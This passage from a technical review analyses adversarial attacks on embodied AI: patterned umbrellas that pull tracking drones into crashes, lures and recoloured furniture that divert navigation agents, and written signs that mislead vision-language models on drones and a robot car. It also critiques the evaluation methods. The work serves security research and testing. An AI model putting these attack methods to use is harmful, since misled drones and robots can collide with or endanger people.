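All three errors are also large relative to the path, which is only a metre wide. If the path was a sine wave, a drone hovering at its midpoint would have an average error of 0.32 metres, slightly better than the best result in the table. The victim may still have been responding to the patches, since a drone that copies the path with a delay or a constant offset would also have a large average error. Hanfeld and colleagues blame the errors on the attacking drone, which could not fly fast because the patch caused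 so much drag.

The flights show that the victim could be distracted from a person, but they are weak evidence that it was led along a chosen path. A stronger test would repeat the flight with the person's walk unchanged and the desired path mirrored left to right. If the patches steer the victim, its flight should be mirrored too. A flight with blank patches would show how much of the effect comes from having another drone in view.

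### How a smaller box brings a drone closer

In *FlyTrap*, the opponent is the person the drone is following, and the pattern is on an umbrella. The opponent wants to draw the drone closer to capture it, bring it within range of other attacks, or make it crash. The opponent controls how far away the drone stops but does not need to make it follow anyone else.

Many drones that follow a target keep their distance much as Luo and colleagues' controller does, except that they try to keep the tracker's box at the size it had when tracking began. If the box shrinks to a small part of the umbrella, the drone approaches until the box returns to that size.

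The stopping distance follows from the geometry of a simple camera. An object of length s at distance d appears f × s / d pixels long, where f depends on the lens. Call the person's length s_h, the umbrella's length s_u and the starting distance d₀. At the start, the box is f × s_h / d₀ pixels long, and the controller tries to keep it that way. Suppose the pattern shrinks the box to a fraction r of the umbrella's length. The drone stops where

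r × f × s_u / d = f × s_h / d₀

and therefore at

d = λ × r × d₀, where λ = s_u / s_h.

The paper defines both r and λ as ratios of areas, but its proof uses them as ratios of lengths, as here. The difference matters because halving an object's length divides its area by four. Take λ = 1.5, r = 0.4 and a starting distance of 12 metres, as an illustration:

| What the numbers mean | Calculation | Stopping distance |
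|---|---|---|
| λ and r both compare lengths | 1.5 × 0.4 × 12 | 7.2 m |
| λ and r both compare areas | √(1.5 × 0.4) × 12 | 9.3 m |
| λ compares lengths, r compares areas | 1.5 × √0.4 × 12 | 11.4 m |

The paper treats 9 metres as close enough to capture a drone with a net, so only the top row would count as a success. The confusion also affects the paper's interpretation of its scores. The paper states that a box with half the umbrella's area halves the distance, but if the umbrella is as long as the person, the drone would stop at √0.5, or 71%, of its starting distance. The measured results are unaffected because they do not depend on the formula.

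According to the formula, a drone can also approach an umbrella with no special pattern. If the umbrella is shorter than the person and the tracker puts its box around the whole umbrella, λ is below 1 and r is 1, so the drone moves closer. A test of a patterned umbrella therefore needs a plain one for comparison.

### Why the box has to keep shrinking

With a fixed r, the drone stops partway. Bringing it from 12 metres to half a metre with λ = 1.5 would require an r of about 0.028. If the umbrella starts at 80 pixels wide in the image, the box would be only 2 pixels wide, and the tracker would have nothing to follow. The scale penalty would also count against such a sudden change in size.

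The FlyTrap researchers solve this with progressive distance-pulling. They simulate how the umbrella would look at a series of decreasing distances and compute one pattern that works at all of them. As the drone approaches, the camera picks up finer detail, and the box shrinks onto a smaller part of the pattern. Without this step, the pattern computed for the MixFormer tracker looked roughly like a standing person, and the box stayed on that figure at every distance.

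The first comparison added the patterns digitally to recorded drone footage. An image counted as a success if the tracker was confident enough and its box was small enough and lay inside the umbrella. The scores are averages over a range of size and confidence thresholds. Progressive patterns averaged 53.6% across four trackers, compared with 33.9% for patterns made without the progressive step. A plain photograph of the target on the umbrella scored 36.0%, so the computed patterns beat it only with the progressive step. With an unfamiliar person in an unfamiliar place, the photograph's score fell to 12.6% and the progressive patterns' score to 34.0%.

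Other people nearby may not disrupt the attack. In one recorded clip, a passer-by walked close to the person with the umbrella, and the box stayed on the pattern. This is partly because the search region shrinks along with the box and so covers less of the surroundings. One clip is not enough to show how well the attack would work in a crowd.

### Carrying the drone forward by hand

The researchers next printed the umbrellas and built a drone that ran the trackers they had used to compute the patterns. Someone carried the drone toward the umbrella, without flying it, until the tracker's box returned to its original size, and the researchers recorded the final distance. They did this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, in the same place and with the same person as in the videos used to compute the patterns.

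| Tracker | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MixFormer, progressive pattern | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet, progressive pattern | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN with AlexNet | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN with MobileNet | 100% | 85.7% | 0% |

The 9-metre column is almost meaningless because, if the starting distances were a metre apart, four of the seven were already within 9 metres before anyone opened the umbrella. The half-metre column is more informative, since none of the ordinary patterns brought the drone that close and both progressive ones did so from every starting distance.

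Carrying the drone closes part of the feedback loop, because each step forward changes what the tracker sees. In the test, the box keeps triggering another step until the drone is within arm's reach. But a person carrying a drone moves slowly and smoothly and stops at the right moment. A flying drone tilts when it accelerates, overshoots, and may lose its target to motion blur. It may also have other software that stops it from getting too close. The 100% figures therefore describe only the tracker and the distance rule, and a flying drone could do better or worse.

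### Flights with commercial drones

The researchers then flew the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, three drones whose software they did not know. Each made ten flights. An observer walked alongside the flight path and measured the horizontal distance using marks on the ground, and the researchers combined this measurement with the drone's altitude. The Neo and the HoverAir are factory-set to follow at about 2 metres, so they started much closer than the Mini 4 Pro.

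| Drone | Starting distance | Final distance counted as success | Fraction of starting distance | Successful flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 9 m | 75% | 60% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 m | 50% | 30% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 0.5 m (crash) | 4% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | 0.5 m (crash) | 25% | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | 0.5 m (crash) | 25% | 80% |

A "crash" here means the drone came within half a metre of the umbrella. In the filmed demonstration with the HoverAir, the person then hit the drone with the umbrella. The rates are rough because ten flights give wide confidence intervals.

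The crash rates alone don't establish that the Mini 4 Pro is the safest of the three, because it had 11.5 metres to cover and the others only 1.5. Overshooting by a metre could turn an approach into a collision for a drone that starts 2 metres away, but not for one that starts 12 metres away. But starting distance may not explain everything. The Mini 4 Pro got to half its starting distance in three flights out of ten, while the Neo got to a quarter of its starting distance in six and the HoverAir did so in eight. The FlyTrap researchers suspect that the two lighter drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on the state of its tracker, and rush to catch up with a target that seems to be getting away. Flying all three from the same distance, where their settings allow it, would help separate these explanations.

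The evidence that the pattern caused the approach is stronger here than in the kidnapping study. None of the drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten repeated tests, so covering the person was not enough. Another computed pattern with a very similar distribution of light and dark also had no effect on any of them, so brightness was not enough either. The Mini 4 Pro's remote control displays the tracker's box. In a recorded flight, the box shrank onto a small part of the umbrella, and the drone then flew forward at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5.

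The attack required the person to point the umbrella at the drone. In simulated views, the pattern still worked when the aim was off by about 10 degrees but was much weaker at 30. The researchers asked 200 people to compare their umbrella with eight on sale, and only ten picked it as the most suspicious. That survey covers only the umbrella's appearance. A threat statement that forbids odd behavior would also have to consider how aiming an umbrella at a drone looks to a bystander.

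The researchers reported the weakness to the manufacturers before publishing. All the flights took place before 22 December 2025, and later software may behave differently. Anyone who relies on these rates should therefore record the software version and repeat the flights.

### Closer pulling or wider transfer

Only the printed pattern computed for MixFormer without the progressive step worked on the commercial drones. In the hand-carried test, this pattern never brought the drone within half a metre. Another pattern did so every time, but in an experiment with a known tracker and a drone that did not fly. No drone in these tests flew itself from 12 metres away to within arm's reach.

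Transfer tests on recorded footage, in which the researchers tried each pattern on the trackers it was not computed for, suggest a reason. Patterns without the progressive step scored 13.1% on average, and progressive ones scored 4.0%. The MixFormer pattern with the human-like figure scored highest, at 18.2%. Any tracker that follows people has to respond to a human shape, so such a figure can work on unknown software. But a figure of fixed size gives a fixed r, so the drone stops partway. The progressive pattern keeps the box shrinking by exploiting fine details of one network, so it has little effect on others.

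An opponent who doesn't know the victim's tracker therefore gets a weaker pull. The researchers argue that this limit is not very serious, since an opponent could buy the same drone and reverse-engineer its software, or use existing methods that search for a pattern by querying the tracker. They did neither for the commercial drones. A variant of the pattern also set off fewer alarms in anomaly detectors, but they computed it with access to the trackers under test.

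The drones may have followed the human-like figure simply because it looks like a small person, in which case the pattern did not need to be computed. The black umbrella and the failed patterns cannot settle this, because none of them showed a recognisable figure. Testing an umbrella with an ordinary drawing of a standing person would settle it. If the drawing attracts the drones just as well, anyone with a printer could carry out the attack without knowing about neural networks, and a defence that looks for unusual computed patterns would miss it. If the drawing has no effect, the computed details matter, and changing the tracker might be enough to stop the attack.

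## Testing navigation and search with altered objects and signs

A robot that follows a target can see it from the start, so an opponent with a poster or a patterned umbrella has to pull the robot away from it. A robot that searches a building for a chair, or follows directions to the kitchen, has not seen its goal yet. It has to judge from each new image whether the goal has appeared, which way to go next and whether to stop. A lure can exploit any of these decisions. An object that resembles the goal can attract the robot, and one beside the route can make it stop too early. Stopping ends the attempt in these tasks, so the robot cannot correct a false stop. Even a lure that the robot inspects and rejects uses up steps it may need later.

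The opponent can also hide the real goal so that the agent walks past it. This has to work in nearly every image that shows the goal, because one correct detection may be enough to bring the agent over. To cause a false stop, the opponent has to fool the agent only once. To lead the agent to a chosen place, the opponent has to fool it at several decisions in a row, and the agent may no longer see the lure by the later ones.

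### A detour that uses up the step limit

Suppose an agent searches for a chair under FOM-Nav's rules, where each step moves it 25 centimetres or turns it 30 degrees, and the search ends after 500 steps. Without interference, it would reach the chair in 380 steps. An adversary hangs a life-size photograph of a chair at the end of a side corridor, 15 metres off the route. The agent takes 60 steps to get there, 12 to look all the way round for a real chair, 6 to turn back and 60 to return. The detour adds 138 steps, so the agent would need 518 to reach the chair and hits the limit 18 steps short.

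A lure D metres off the route adds 8D + 18 steps, ignoring the turns at the corridor entrance. Each metre takes four steps out and four back. How far away the lure has to be depends on how many steps the agent has to spare.

| Steps needed without the lure | Steps to spare | Detour that exhausts them |
|---|---|---|
| 380 | 120 | more than 12.75 m |
| 250 | 250 | more than 29 m |
| 150 | 350 | more than 41.5 m |

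Few buildings have a 40-metre side corridor, so one detour will rarely defeat an agent that searches quickly. An agent that forgets what it has already checked is easier to defeat, because it can be lured back repeatedly. If the lure is 12 metres away, each visit takes 114 steps. An agent that needs 150 of its 500 steps for the search can make three visits with 8 steps to spare, but not a fourth. Testers should therefore count visits to the lure as well as failed searches.

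The grade of control here is failure, with a temporary diversion on the way. It would be leading only if the agent stopped at the photograph. In the 15-metre example, the agent ends at most 4.5 metres from the real chair, so a tester who recorded only the final distance would conclude that the lure had hardly worked.

### Early attacks that made agents fail

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, attacked agents that walk through a simulated house to answer a question, such as what colour the car is. Their program finds the three views that most influenced the agent's decision and recolours the objects visible in them by at most 32 of 256 brightness levels. People can still recognise the objects. With white-box access, the attack lowered the share of correct answers from 50.2% to 6.2% when the agent started 10 steps from the object. Random noise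 also lowers accuracy, but by less. In a smaller test of 110 questions, the agent answered 22.1% correctly with random noise and 5.7% with the computed textures.

Another version of the attack was meant to make the agent stop early, not to send it to a destination the opponent chose. An agent that started 50 steps away normally covered about a third of the distance to the object, but only about 2% when the textures were altered. From 10 steps away, the attack made almost no difference because the agent barely approached the object even without it.

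In *Consistent Attack*, Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2022) added one fixed noise pattern to every image the agent received. The agents had to find their way through a building to a given point, but did not have to recognise a goal. The tests ran in Habitat, a simulator that can load scans of real buildings, and each episode was limited to 500 actions. In one set of 994 episodes, an agent with a colour camera succeeded 83% of the time without the noise and 1% with it. To compute the pattern, Ying and colleagues needed only five sample runs and a record of whether each one reached its goal, and they gave more weight to the later steps of successful runs. A simpler pattern that treated all images as unrelated was nearly as effective in that test, reducing the success rate to 5%. They report no comparison with random noise of the same strength, so it is unclear how much the computation added.

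The experiments added the noise digitally, although Ying and colleagues suggest that a sticker on the sensor could produce it, and Wang and colleagues' survey of navigation safety lists the method as a physical attack. A stranger can rarely attach anything to a robot's lens. The experiments also showed only that the attack can make agents fail. Some agents ended far from their goals, but in places that no attacker had chosen.

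### Hiding the goal from every side

An attacker who can reach the goal object doesn't need access to the camera. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, put a patch on the object the agent was looking for, such as a television or a sofa. Their agent recognised objects with a separate detector, and they used white-box access to that detector to compute a patch that would stop it recognising the goal.

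The agent might approach from any direction, so a patch computed for one picture would soon fail. Chen and colleagues placed simulated cameras in circles of different sizes around the object and discarded views in which the detector missed the object even without the patch. They then rendered the patched object from the remaining positions and adjusted the pattern to increase the detector's total error. After that, they adjusted the transparency of each part of the patch to make it less conspicuous. They expected that adjusting pattern and transparency at the same time would lead to conflicting changes to the patch.

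For a television, they measured how often the detector missed it from different positions.

| What is on the television | Views in which the detector missed it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% |
| Patch with a random pattern | 30% |
| Patch computed without a 3D renderer | 74% |
| Altered surface over the whole object, as in Liu and colleagues' 2020 attack | 85% |
| Patch computed from many views | 89% |
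| The same patch with adjusted transparency | 98% |

The paper describes 100 test views, separate from the 20 used to compute the patch. But its top figure, 98.35%, is not a whole number of views out of 100. All six figures fit a total of 121 views, with the top one matching 119, so the test probably included the views used to compute the patch. This hardly affects the best result, since the detector found the television in only two views.

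The agent still found that television in 60% of its attempts, down from 100% without the patch. Recognising the television in a single image can be enough to defeat the attack. If the detector recognised it in 2% of images, independently each time, an agent that saw it in 50 images would recognise it at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Consecutive images look alike, so the real chance is probably lower, but the agent still has many opportunities to find the goal even if the patch works 98% of the time.

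In Habitat, with scans of real homes, average success across six kinds of object fell from 94.9% to 72.5%. Altering the object's whole surface lowered it only to 84.4%, though that method worked better on plants. The percentages for each kind are consistent with 100 episodes in total, 12 to 25 per kind, so differences between objects are uncertain. For plants, the agent succeeded in 6 of 16 episodes when the whole surface was altered, compared with 10 of 16 under the other method.

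The patch also caused detours. A successful run's score is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the agent took, and a failed run scores zero. For beds, the success rate stayed at 94%, but the average score fell from 56 to 46 because the agent took longer routes. For televisions, the score fell from 63 to 15, whereas the drop in success alone would have lowered it only to about 38. The study shows that the patch can make the agent fail, but the patch only hid the goal and did not direct the agent to another one. It has not been tested on a real robot.

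### Furniture that leads an agent to a chosen place

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) gave the agent another destination in *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*. Their attack targets HAMT, a network that follows written directions through scans of real homes. At each fixed viewpoint, HAMT receives a full panorama and either moves to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops. The attacker recolours one piece of furniture beside the route without knowing what directions the agent will have or how it will arrive.

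The program first picks a path from the furniture to a viewpoint at least 3 metres from the agent's real goal. It then changes the colours to minimise

L = − Σ ln π(vₜ | I, path so far, images so far)

where vₜ is the opponent's preferred choice at step t, I is the written instruction and π is the probability that the network gives to that choice. If the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to two moves and a stop, their product is 0.36 and L is 1.02. Lowering L therefore raises the probability of the whole path. The program averages L over several instructions and ways of approaching the furniture, so that the colours also work for others.

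A renderer that can trace each pixel back to the furniture's surface supplies the gradient. The program renders the furniture from the viewpoint beside it and from the next two viewpoints on the attacker's path. In a smaller comparison, the agent reached the attacker's destination in 19% of runs with all three viewpoints and 4% with only the first. The furniture has to influence the agent both when the agent is closest and as it walks away.

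Yang and colleagues tested the method on instructions that were new to both the agent and the attack. R2R and RxR are collections of directions for the same buildings, and the directions in RxR are longer.

| Outcome | R2R, original | R2R, altered | RxR, original | RxR, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stops beside the furniture (separate attack) | 1.0% | 76.0% | 14.2% | 25.2% |
| Agent stops within 3 m of the opponent's destination | 3.7% | 21.6% | 5.5% | 20.5% |
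| Agent comes within 3 m of it at any time | 11.4% | 38.5% | 35.4% | 78.7% |
| Agent stops within 3 m of its real goal | 82.4% | 53.9% | 59.1% | 25.6% |

The false stop in the top row lets the opponent choose where the trip ends, but only among places the agent would have passed anyway. Leading the agent somewhere else worked much less often. If each choice had gone the opponent's way 76% of the time, three moves and a stop would all have succeeded in 33% of runs.

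A confused agent might also reach the opponent's destination by chance. The R2R figures, from 273 runs, allow a rough check. With the original furniture, the agent missed its real goal in 48 runs and stopped at the opponent's destination in 10, or 21% as many. With the altered furniture, it missed its goal in 126 runs and stopped at the opponent's destination in 59, or 47% as many. If the altered furniture had only made the agent fail more often, it would be expected to stop there in about 26 runs. This is good evidence that the furniture led the agent to the opponent's destination, although the two goals can be as little as 3 metres apart, so one stop may count for both. A stricter comparison would use the same furniture with colours computed for a different destination.

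In RxR, the agent came near the opponent's destination in 79% of runs but usually kept walking. Yang and colleagues think this is because RxR's training routes are longer, so the agent has learned not to stop after only a few moves. The failure to stop would not matter to an opponent who only needs the robot to pass a certain spot.

The attack is still far from practical in a real building. The attacker needs the network's parameters and a textured 3D model of the rooms, and the furniture has to fill at least 40% of one of the 36 images that make up the panorama. The test also forced the agent along its correct route until it reached the furniture. The 21.6% therefore applies only once an agent has reached the furniture, and does not account for agents that would have gone wrong earlier.

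### Searching for a disturbance without the network's parameters

*AdvNav* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attacks an agent without using its parameters or gradients. The attack program adds smooth, haze-like noise to every camera image, runs the agent along the whole route, and measures how far the agent goes wrong. It tries ten noise patterns per round, combines and varies the best ones, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds. If the agent still follows the right route, the program measures how close the agent came to choosing a wrong move at each step.

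This method requires more access than the term "black-box" suggests. The program needs the probability the agent gives to every available move, the correct route, and the ability to edit the camera image directly. It takes an average of 6.8 rounds, or about 68 complete runs, per instruction. The method suits a developer testing an agent in a simulator better than an outsider who meets a robot in a corridor.

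Li, Jiang and colleagues tested HAMT and MapGPT, which uses a general-purpose vision-language model to choose each move. They also tested simpler disturbances with the same number of tries. The table shows the share of routes that the agent completed without a disturbance but failed with one.

| Disturbance | HAMT | MapGPT using Qwen3-VL | MapGPT using GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter or darker image | 7.7% | 48.6% | 55.3% |
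| Black patch over part of the image | 38.7% | 17.8% | 27.4% |
| Random grain | 19.1% | 58.8% | 76.9% |
| Haze-like noise | 49.7% | 66.0% | 87.3% |

Ordinary grain harms MapGPT nearly as much as the haze does, so MapGPT seems to be vulnerable mostly to poor images in general. The failure rate without a disturbance is zero by definition, because only completed routes count. But a language model may give a different answer when asked again. If an agent fails 5% of the time on a route that it usually completes, it has a 97% chance of failing at least once in 68 undisturbed reruns. If a search ends at the first failure, a tester could therefore mistake a chance failure for a successful attack. The tester should rerun the final noise pattern several times and compare the results with those from the same number of undisturbed runs. HAMT's results don't have this problem because it always takes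 its most probable move.

The program searches for noise that takes the agent farther from its goal or makes its path less efficient. It does not steer the agent toward any particular place, so the study shows only that noise can make the agent fail.

### Signs that work by their meaning

Agents that use vision-language models can also read, so an opponent can attack them with plain words instead of the computed colours that the other attacks need. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put written signs in front of drones and a small robot car. The opponent has no access to the model's parameters, but can query the model in advance and knows the developers' task instructions.

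A second language model generates a short phrase from a description of the task and the decision that the opponent wants. The program adds the phrase to several pictures of the scene and runs the victim on each one. The second model then uses the results to generate another phrase. Once the program has about ten candidates, it searches over wording and colour together. It samples combinations, keeps those that changed the victim's decision in the most pictures, and samples more like them, much as Lin and colleagues' program did with sequences of game actions.

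Testing each sign on several pictures serves the same purpose as Chen and colleagues' ring of cameras. In the landing task described below, signs tailored to one picture worked 84% of the time on that picture but 48% on new ones. Signs chosen for several pictures worked 73% of the time on those and 71% on new ones.

In one task, a drone looks for a particular police car using CloudTrack, a system in which a detector finds the cars in view and a vision-language model checks each one against a description. The opponent labels a civilian car as a police car. In the other task, a drone must choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing, and the opponent puts a sign on the dangerous one. Burbano and colleagues tested the signs on simulated pictures that they had not used to develop the signs. The percentages measure how often the model chose what the opponent wanted.

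| Task | Model | No sign | With sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the police car | GPT-4o | 0% | 91% |
| Find the police car | InternVL | 15% | 67% |
| Choose a roof | GPT-4o | 0% | 71% |
| Choose a roof | InternVL | 22% | 52% |

Wording mattered more than colour. For the police car, poor wording in the best colours never fooled GPT-4o, while good wording in plain colours fooled it 87% of the time. Landing needed both, and the success rate rose from 26% with plain colours to 73% with chosen ones. SceneTAP, an earlier method that writes text for each picture without refining it, reached 77% on the police car and 6% on landing.

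A robot that follows only its owner's instructions could still be misled by a police label on a civilian car, because the label is not an instruction. Real police cars also have labels, so a search system has good reason to read them. In one example, the real police car was unmarked, and GPT-4o rejected both cars until the civilian one was labeled. A fairer test would include a properly marked police car, so that the system had to choose between it and the labeled civilian car.

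The police-car results come from still pictures, so they show false recognition but not diversion, which would require a drone to follow the wrong car. For landing, Burbano and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in AirSim, a drone simulator. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs. A drone choosing at random would have landed there about half the time, so the sign led the drone rather than just confusing it, although the test covered only two landing places in one simulated scene. A blank board on the same roof would show how much of the effect came from the words, and moving the sign to the other roof would show whether the drone follows it.

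The tests with the robot car used real printed signs, but only to influence whether the car proceeded or stopped. With another vehicle blocking the way, GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed in 4% of photographs without a sign and 88% with a sign on that vehicle. For InternVL, the figures were 17% and 54%. These signs could cause a collision, but they did not determine where the car went. The comparison photographs had no board, so these tests also lacked a blank sign as a control.

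Signs in Chinese, Spanish, and a mixture of Spanish and English also changed the decisions of a driving system that used GPT-4o. If the threat statement forbids anything a bystander would find odd, the tester has to consider which languages bystanders read.

### Rearranged objects and shorter instructions

Some changes make an embodied agent fail without luring it. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) rearranged the objects around robot arms so that a normal movement would cause an accident. For example, a robot told to clear a desk might pull out a book that now supports something heavy. In simulation, five robot policies caused the accident in 83% of such scenes on average. On real robots, three policies did so in 82% of 420 trials.

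These robots mostly made the same movements as in the safe scenes, and the accidents happened because they did not adapt. This is a serious safety problem, but it isn't steering, because the opponent did not change where the robots went. The high rate is also partly built into the test, since Liu and colleagues kept a scene only if the normal movement caused an accident there. A robot that performs its task well will therefore often cause an accident.

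The comparison is still useful for testing lures. Besides the safe and dangerous layouts, Liu and colleagues built a third kind, in which they moved the same objects about as far without creating the danger, for example by putting the heavy object beside the book. The real robots caused accidents in only 1.2% of trials with these layouts, so an unfamiliar arrangement was not enough to cause them. A similar control for the chair photograph in the side corridor would be the same photograph cut into squares and shuffled. If the agent still walks over to it, something other than a resemblance to a chair is attracting the agent.

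An agent can also do worse when nothing in the scene has changed. In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) shortened household instructions without changing the task and tested six agents in AI2-THOR, a simulator of indoor rooms. For instance, they cut "Take the cup from the fridge" to "Take the cup" if it was still clear which cup was meant. Success fell by about a fifth relative to the full instructions, and the agents returned an empty plan about one and a half times as often. These failures occurred without an adversary, so they belong in the baseline for measuring attacks.

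The missing words sometimes specified where to look. An agent that has to search for the cup will probably pass more places where an opponent could put a lure, but Qu and colleagues did not test this. A tester could try the same lure with the full and shortened versions of an instruction. Each version would need its own trials without the lure, because the shortened one may cause more failures even when no lure is present.

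## Measuring whether the agent was steered

When a robot leaves by the wrong door, an opponent may have led it there. But the robot may lose its target just as often without an opponent, or it may have stopped following because somebody blocked its view. To separate these explanations, a tester runs the same episodes under six conditions that differ only in the opponent.

| Condition | What the robot encounters | Explanation it rules out if the learned opponent has a much larger effect |
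|---|---|---|
| No opponent | Its target and the usual surroundings | The robot fails this often anyway |
| Harmless object | A plain object of the opponent's size, in the same place or on the same route | Anything that size would block the view as much |
| Random opponent | Someone who looks like the opponent and walks between random points | Any moving lookalike would do |
| Scripted opponent | Someone who follows a fixed rule, such as crossing in front of the target halfway | A simple trick would do as well |
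| Learned opponent | An opponent trained against this robot | |
| Unseen learned opponent | The same opponent, left out of the camera image but still physically present | The effect comes from contact or obstruction |

A scripted opponent that does as well as the learned one doesn't clear the robot. It shows that the attack needs no training.

Comparing an attack with a harmless object can change the conclusion a great deal. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) put patches into the camera images of simulated robot arms. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 91% of a set of long tasks without a patch, 80% with a patch of random pixels and 9% with a computed patch. For the older OpenVLA, the figures were 54.2%, 24.2% and 0.8%. A random patch caused only a small part of the loss in the newer model but more than half of it in the older one.

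Wu and colleagues also tested whether random errors of the same size would do as much harm as the patch. They measured how far the patch changed each action, then added equally large errors in random directions. In both cases they removed the disturbance after about two seconds and let the arm continue. The arm completed the task in 89.9% of episodes after the random errors, but in 36.2% after the patch. A tester can likewise remove the opponent partway through a following robot's run and record whether the robot finds its target again.

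Gleave and colleagues used the unseen condition to show that their collapsed blocker won because of what the runner saw. In a closed loop, however, a learned opponent reacts to the robot, so it may take a different route if the robot no longer responds to it. The tester should therefore also replay the opponent's route from the visible run.

### Keeping the episodes the same

In a simulator, "the same episode" should mean the same starting state, target route and random seed. Saving and reloading the simulator may not be enough. Wu and colleagues found that the standard saved state in their simulator left out part of the gripper's controller, the latest camera observation and some scene settings. The tester can check for such omissions by reloading an episode with no opponent and seeing whether the robot repeats the same actions.

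Physical conditions can change during testing. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) reports that a shirt-folding robot succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, then in none of 8 from the same starting positions after someone reorganised the lab. A tester who ran all the trials without attacks before the reorganisation and all the trials with attacks after it would have attributed the whole drop to the adversary.

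*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) avoids this by testing in bundles. The operator sets up one starting position and runs every policy from it in random order, without knowing which is which, before moving to the next. For steering, each bundle would contain one target route and all the opponent conditions. The people in the hall can see who is walking there, so someone else can score the trial from a recording that shows only the robot's position.

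The scorer needs written criteria because observers can disagree about whether the same run succeeded. Kress-Gazit and colleagues report that when three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table, two called it a failure and one called it a success. For a following robot, the criteria should state in advance whether stopping between two doors counts as reaching either.

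### What each measure hides

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated reward | Sum of the rewards for every step | Where the robot went, and whether it lost the target early or followed it badly |
| Episode length | Steps until the target has been lost for a set time, or until the limit | Long periods spent following someone else, broken by glimpses of the target |
| Success rate | Share of episodes that meet the task's criterion | How the failures differ, and brief diversions within successes |
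| Tracking rate | Share of steps with the target properly in view | How early the episode ended |
| Collision rate | Share of episodes with contact | That a robot which stops early has fewer chances to collide |
| Distance to the opponent's chosen path | Average distance from the robot to that path | That the target may have walked the same way |
| Open-loop attack success | Share of recorded images that produce the output the opponent wants | What the robot would have seen next |
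| Closed-loop attack success | Share of runs that end as the opponent wants | How often that would have happened without the opponent |

Some of these measures can disagree about the same tracker. In Zhong and colleagues' room with four random distractors, their tracker averaged 290 steps when trained without a teacher and 193 without an attention mechanism. But the version trained without a teacher collected less reward (76 against 128) and succeeded slightly less often. It probably kept its target in view but not in the right place. Episodes ended only after the tracker had lost its target for five seconds in a row, so a robot could follow a stranger for four seconds, glimpse its target and continue the episode.

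Tracking rate depends on whether the tester divides by the steps the robot ran or the steps it should have run. Suppose an episode should last 500 steps, but the robot loses its target after following it for 90, and the episode ends 10 steps later. The robot tracked its target for 90% of the 100 steps it ran, but 18% of the full 500. An adversary that makes the robot fail quickly would hardly affect the first figure.

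The usual tracking measures don't show whether the opponent achieved its goal. The most direct check is to change that goal and see whether the robot's behavior changes with it. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) did something similar with robot arms. Moving the same patch to another object moved the disruption to that object, without new computation. This controls which object the arm fails with, but it does not bring the arm to a chosen place.

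Open-loop success is easy to measure and overrate. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that success on a single step doesn't show whether an adversary can exploit feedback or maintain its effect after a correction. For printed patterns, *AdvScene* (2026) argues for reporting the range of viewpoints and conditions in which a patch works, instead of a single success rate.

### An average that hides how an attack works

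*FlyTrap* averages its umbrella scores over 81 combinations of two thresholds, one for the box's size as a fraction of the umbrella's area and one for the tracker's confidence. Each threshold runs from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

Suppose a pattern shrinks the box to exactly half the umbrella's area in every image, with full confidence. It passes at the size thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 and fails at the other four, so it scores 5/9, or 56%. *FlyTrap* gives 50%, which would be the score if the thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Either way, the pattern has the same effect in every image, and its score can't rise unless the box shrinks further.

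| What the pattern does | Score |
|---|---|
| Shrinks the box to half in every image, full confidence | 56% |
| Shrinks the box to a twentieth in half the images, no effect in the rest | 50% |
| Shrinks the box to a twentieth in every image, confidence 0.5 | 56% |

These patterns would affect a drone differently. The one in the top row would draw it part of the way every time. The one in the middle row might make it lurch forward and back. The effect of the last would depend on the drone's own confidence threshold, and a drone that ignores boxes below 0.6 would not react.

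The scores also predicted the hand-carried tests poorly. Among the patterns made without the progressive step, the one for SiamRPN with AlexNet scored 17.0% on recorded images and the one for MobileNet scored 32.1%. Yet the drone came within 6 metres in all seven trials with the AlexNet pattern and in six of seven with the MobileNet pattern. A tester who wants to know whether a drone will come within a given distance should report the pass rate at the matching box size, then measure the distance in a closed loop.

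### How many trials are enough

In *FlyTrap*, one commercial drone crashed in six of ten flights and another in eight of ten. The Clopper–Pearson method gives the range of true crash rates compatible with each result. For the first drone, the lower limit is the rate at which six or more crashes in ten flights would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which six or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

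| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 7 of 7 | 100% | 59% to 100% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% |

If the true success rate were 59%, the limit for seven in seven, the probability of seven successes in a row would be 0.59⁷, or about 2.5%. A perfect record in seven trials is therefore compatible with an attack that fails about four times in ten.

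To compare two conditions, the tester needs the uncertainty of the difference. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 episodes without an opponent and in 80 of 100 with one. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.05

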